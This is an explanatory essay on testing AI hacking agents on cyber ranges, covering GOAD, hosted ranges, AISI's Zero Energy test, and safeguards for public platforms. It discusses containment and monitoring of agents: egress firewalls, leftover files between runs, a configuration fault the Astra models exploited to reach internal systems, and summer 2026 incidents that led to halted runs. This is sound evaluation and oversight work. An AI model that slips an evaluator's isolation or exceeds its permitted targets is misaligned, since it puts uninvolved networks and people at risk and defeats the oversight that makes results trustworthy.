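GOAD, short for Game of Active Directory, fills that gap. Active Directory is Microsoft's system for managing a company's users and computers, and GOAD is a free, deliberately vulnerable network built on it by the security company Orange Cyberdefense. The main version has five Windows machines. Its installation scripts download software, so the evaluator has to build the network with internet access and take the snapshots before isolating it. The default passwords and attack paths are public. An evaluator can change the passwords before building the network, but changing the attack paths takes much more work.

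Downloadable machines, such as those on VulnHub, are complete computers that an evaluator can run offline. Their main weakness is age. Suppose an author built a machine in 2016 with a single intended way to become root. Researchers have since published other flaws in the same version of Linux, and an agent that knows one of them can skip the intended path. The machine gets easier as more flaws are published, so its original difficulty rating no longer applies.

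### Hosted ranges and Hack The Box's AI Range

Several companies now sell ready-made environments for testing AI agents. What is known about them comes mostly from the vendors themselves.

Hack The Box (2025) announced its AI Range on 3 December 2025, which it called the first controlled cyber range built to test autonomous AI security agents. The company promises thousands of continuously updated targets for attack and defence, and says agents and people work on them side by side. It measures the results against established lists of attack techniques and security skills.

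The Enterprise Edition followed in October 2026. In Help Net Security's *Hack The Box helps enterprises evaluate AI agents for cybersecurity roles*, the company says AI labs, government customers and large cloud providers had by then tested the original range. Customers of the new edition assign their own agent a role, such as penetration tester, and receive a score for that role, a pass or fail for each environment, and a record of results over time. Hack The Box says it regularly adds environments "while maintaining appraisal integrity", but the article doesn't explain how.

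It also doesn't describe how the range isolates agents, and neither does Help Net Security's article on the original launch, *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents*. The word "controlled" could mean anything from a private network to a set of usage rules. *The Death of the CTF* reports fresh instances, which would deal with leftovers, but this doesn't establish whether the range blocks egress, whether flags change between runs, or whether customers can see the full logs behind a pass.

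Cloud Range, another training company, does advertise a "secure, isolated range environment" with repeatable scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range launches AI Validation Range to safely test and secure AI* (2026). The stated purpose is to protect the customer's production systems and the integrity of the model's data. That protection is useful, but a range can keep an agent away from a company's real servers and still let it find files from its last run. In September, according to Help Net Security's *Cloud Range lets SOCs benchmark AI agents against human defenders* (2026), the company added a five-step procedure for deciding how much independence an agent should have.

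SpecterOps, an American security company, also builds ranges to order. Its *Cyber Ranges for AI* offers dozens of ready-made scenarios. The company promises to run many copies at once, which would avoid the one-machine-at-a-time limit that probably applies on Hack The Box. It also quotes AISI thanking it for its work on AISI's earlier ranges.

A buyer can ask any of these companies to meet the same requirements, and should also ask to run the tests. For example, the buyer could leave a marker file in one run and look for it in the next, which a vendor confident in its isolation has little reason to refuse.

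### Zero Energy, a private range with a fault

A private range gives the evaluator the most control but doesn't guarantee a correct result. The best recent example is Zero Energy, the simulated company network on which AISI timed the two Astra models. AISI reported the results on 1 December 2026.

AISI built the Zero Energy range with SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The range took five months "to design, build, and secure for testing", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security describes three separate Active Directory installations, for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. The defences include a special workstation for administrators, protected internal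 traffic, and attack-detection software on the computers.

AISI's earlier ranges contained a planned route for the attacker, but Zero Energy has none. The agent started on a Kali Linux computer with no login details for the company's network. It had to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research network, and AISI gave it no hints.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
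|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The model is a small part of the expense, since a dozen runs at its median cost come to about $2,000, far less than five months of specialists' work.

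AISI meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into its outer machines first, but an error in the range's network configuration let them reach internal systems without doing so. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the models therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they had no login credentials.

The runs show that both Astra models could take over the research network from such a position, but not how often they would have got in from outside. If a model could get past the outer machines half the time, for instance, its success rate from the intended start would have been about 50% instead of 100%. The outer stage would also have taken time, so the reported median times are probably too short for the whole attack.

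More runs would not have revealed the difference. Twelve successes in twelve runs are consistent with a success rate between about 74% and 100%, but only for attacks from the easier starting position. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more reliable. That older model failed even though it probably had the same advantage, since the fault was in the cyber range.

The score alone would not have revealed the fault, because the scrambled password is the same whichever way the model got in. A simple connection test might have missed it too, because the fault gave the models no access until they exploited it. An agent told to search for gaps in the boundary would have been more likely to find it beforehand.

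If a range has no planned route, the evaluator also has no known solution to rehearse. Until the Astra models succeeded, AISI could not have been sure the task was possible, and an agent could have failed either because it was weak or because the range was unsolvable. The evaluator of such a range can still check that ordinary users can log in and work, and that each boundary blocks the traffic it should.

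AISI met several of the other requirements. It kept internet access off during all the runs, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI separately monitored the models' actions to keep them within the test's limits. AISI also disclosed the fault and the interrupted run. In the next version, it plans to strengthen the network isolation and deliberately test starting positions both outside and inside the network.

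### What isolated copies lose

Some researchers prefer public competitions and live targets, with good reason: new competition tasks have no published solutions, and thousands of people attempt them at the same time as the agents. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* describes Cyber Apocalypse, a 2025 contest in which four AI agents faced nearly 18,000 human players. The best agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges and finished 859th. To get any human comparison on a private range, an evaluator would have to pay people to attack it, and could afford only a few.

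Such comparisons are less precise than they look. The agent in 859th place was in the top 10% of all teams but only the top 21% of active ones, so about half of the teams must have been inactive. Sources also disagree on the size of the earlier contest that Palisade Research held with Hack The Box. Hack The Box counts 403 human teams, while The Decoder counts about 150. Even a rough comparison with thousands of people is still more useful than having no comparison.

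Isolated ranges are also less realistic. In July 2026 AISI acknowledged that its ranges had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Zero Energy added defensive software, but nobody monitored or responded to its alerts. AISI also had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The network had no cloud services or real users, and its software lacked recent security updates. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC warned for reasons like these that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

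This argument favours tests on real company networks more than tests on Hack The Box. An ordinary practice machine has no cloud services or working employees either, and usually nobody defends it. Other players make a shared platform less predictable, but finding a stranger's exploit script in a temporary folder isn't typical of attacking a real company. Freshness and comparison with humans are much stronger reasons to use public platforms.

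Fixed ranges have an advantage over regularly refreshed ones, because an evaluator can use the same test for years. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two purpose-built ranges. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. An evaluator could not make that comparison on Hack The Box's active machines, because the platform would have replaced the whole set several times in those 18 months.

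### New content on private instances

An evaluator can get much of the benefit of both by running new targets in a closed environment. It can commission new machines and keep them unpublished, or ask a platform, as part of the service agreement, for private copies of machines it hasn't released yet.

If the agents attack a new machine before its release, they cannot use published write-ups. The platform can then release it to human players and record how long they take. Some of those players may use AI, so the evaluator might check the times by paying a small group of people to solve the machine under supervision.

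Current commercial software is another source of fresh targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test suite called FrontierCyber, in which the model attacks real, up-to-date software and hardware with no planted weakness. The model has a goal that the evaluator can verify, but no prepared route to it. Published solutions can't help much with a flaw that nobody has found yet. But a successful run may uncover a dangerous flaw in a product that people use. The evaluator then has to keep the log secret and tell the manufacturer, and other researchers can't check the result until there is a fix.

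New targets also make it hard to compare this year's score with last year's. An evaluator can deal with this by keeping a few old targets and running the old and new models on both sets. If the old model does much worse on the new set, the new targets are probably harder, though published solutions may also have helped it on the old set.

A private instance is no longer fresh once its contents leak. Publishing a transcript reveals the solution, and sending commands and output to a model provider may also reveal it if the provider trains on them. The evaluator should check whether the provider's terms allow such training and treat a target as no longer usable once its solution is public.

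### A minimum standard for public platforms

Some evaluators will still use a public platform because they can't afford a private range or need the platform's newest machines. They can't meet all the requirements, since the operator controls the snapshots, the VPN and some of the timing. Such an evaluation needs to meet at least the conditions below.

The evaluator needs written permission, from someone entitled to give it, both to run an agent and to publish the results. The operator should also know which account and address the agent will use and when it will run. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports the agency's interim advice to make an agent's activity easy for other organisations to trace to its owner. This helps the operator reach the right person quickly if something goes wrong.

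The target has to be a dedicated instance. Hack The Box now provides one for every ordinary machine, but the evaluator should still start a new copy for each run. A multi-machine lab shared with strangers doesn't meet the standard, however carefully the evaluator works. Results from such a lab can help improve an agent, but nobody should report them as a measured success rate.

A firewall on the evaluator's side has to enforce the list of permitted targets. It should let the agent's computer connect only to the current target address and accept incoming connections only from that address, so that reverse shells work but other players can't get in. The evaluator has to update the list whenever the target's address changes. To test the firewall, it is enough to disconnect the VPN, try a forbidden address and check the log to confirm that the firewall blocked the attempt. The VPN must be off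 because the test must not send traffic to other players' addresses, which could break the platform's rules.

A person has to monitor the run and be able to stop it at once. After the incidents of summer 2026, the NCSC said that detecting a problem afterwards "will not be enough" and called for real-time oversight. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of the alert in July, which was quick for an organisation, but an agent sending 1,000 probes per second can send 3.6 million in an hour. Nobody can watch a 40-hour run continuously, so the evaluator needs automatic alerts and people who take turns responding to them. If nobody is available overnight, the evaluator should pause the agent or schedule shorter runs.

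The evaluator should disclose every interruption, including those in successful runs. The published results should include how many runs the evaluator started, how each one ended, and which ones the success rate excludes. They should also include the dates and machine names, so that readers can check whether a write-up was public at the time. If an agent succeeded in 9 of 20 runs and 4 others were cut short because their machines expired, the evaluator should report both 9 of 20 and 9 of 16.
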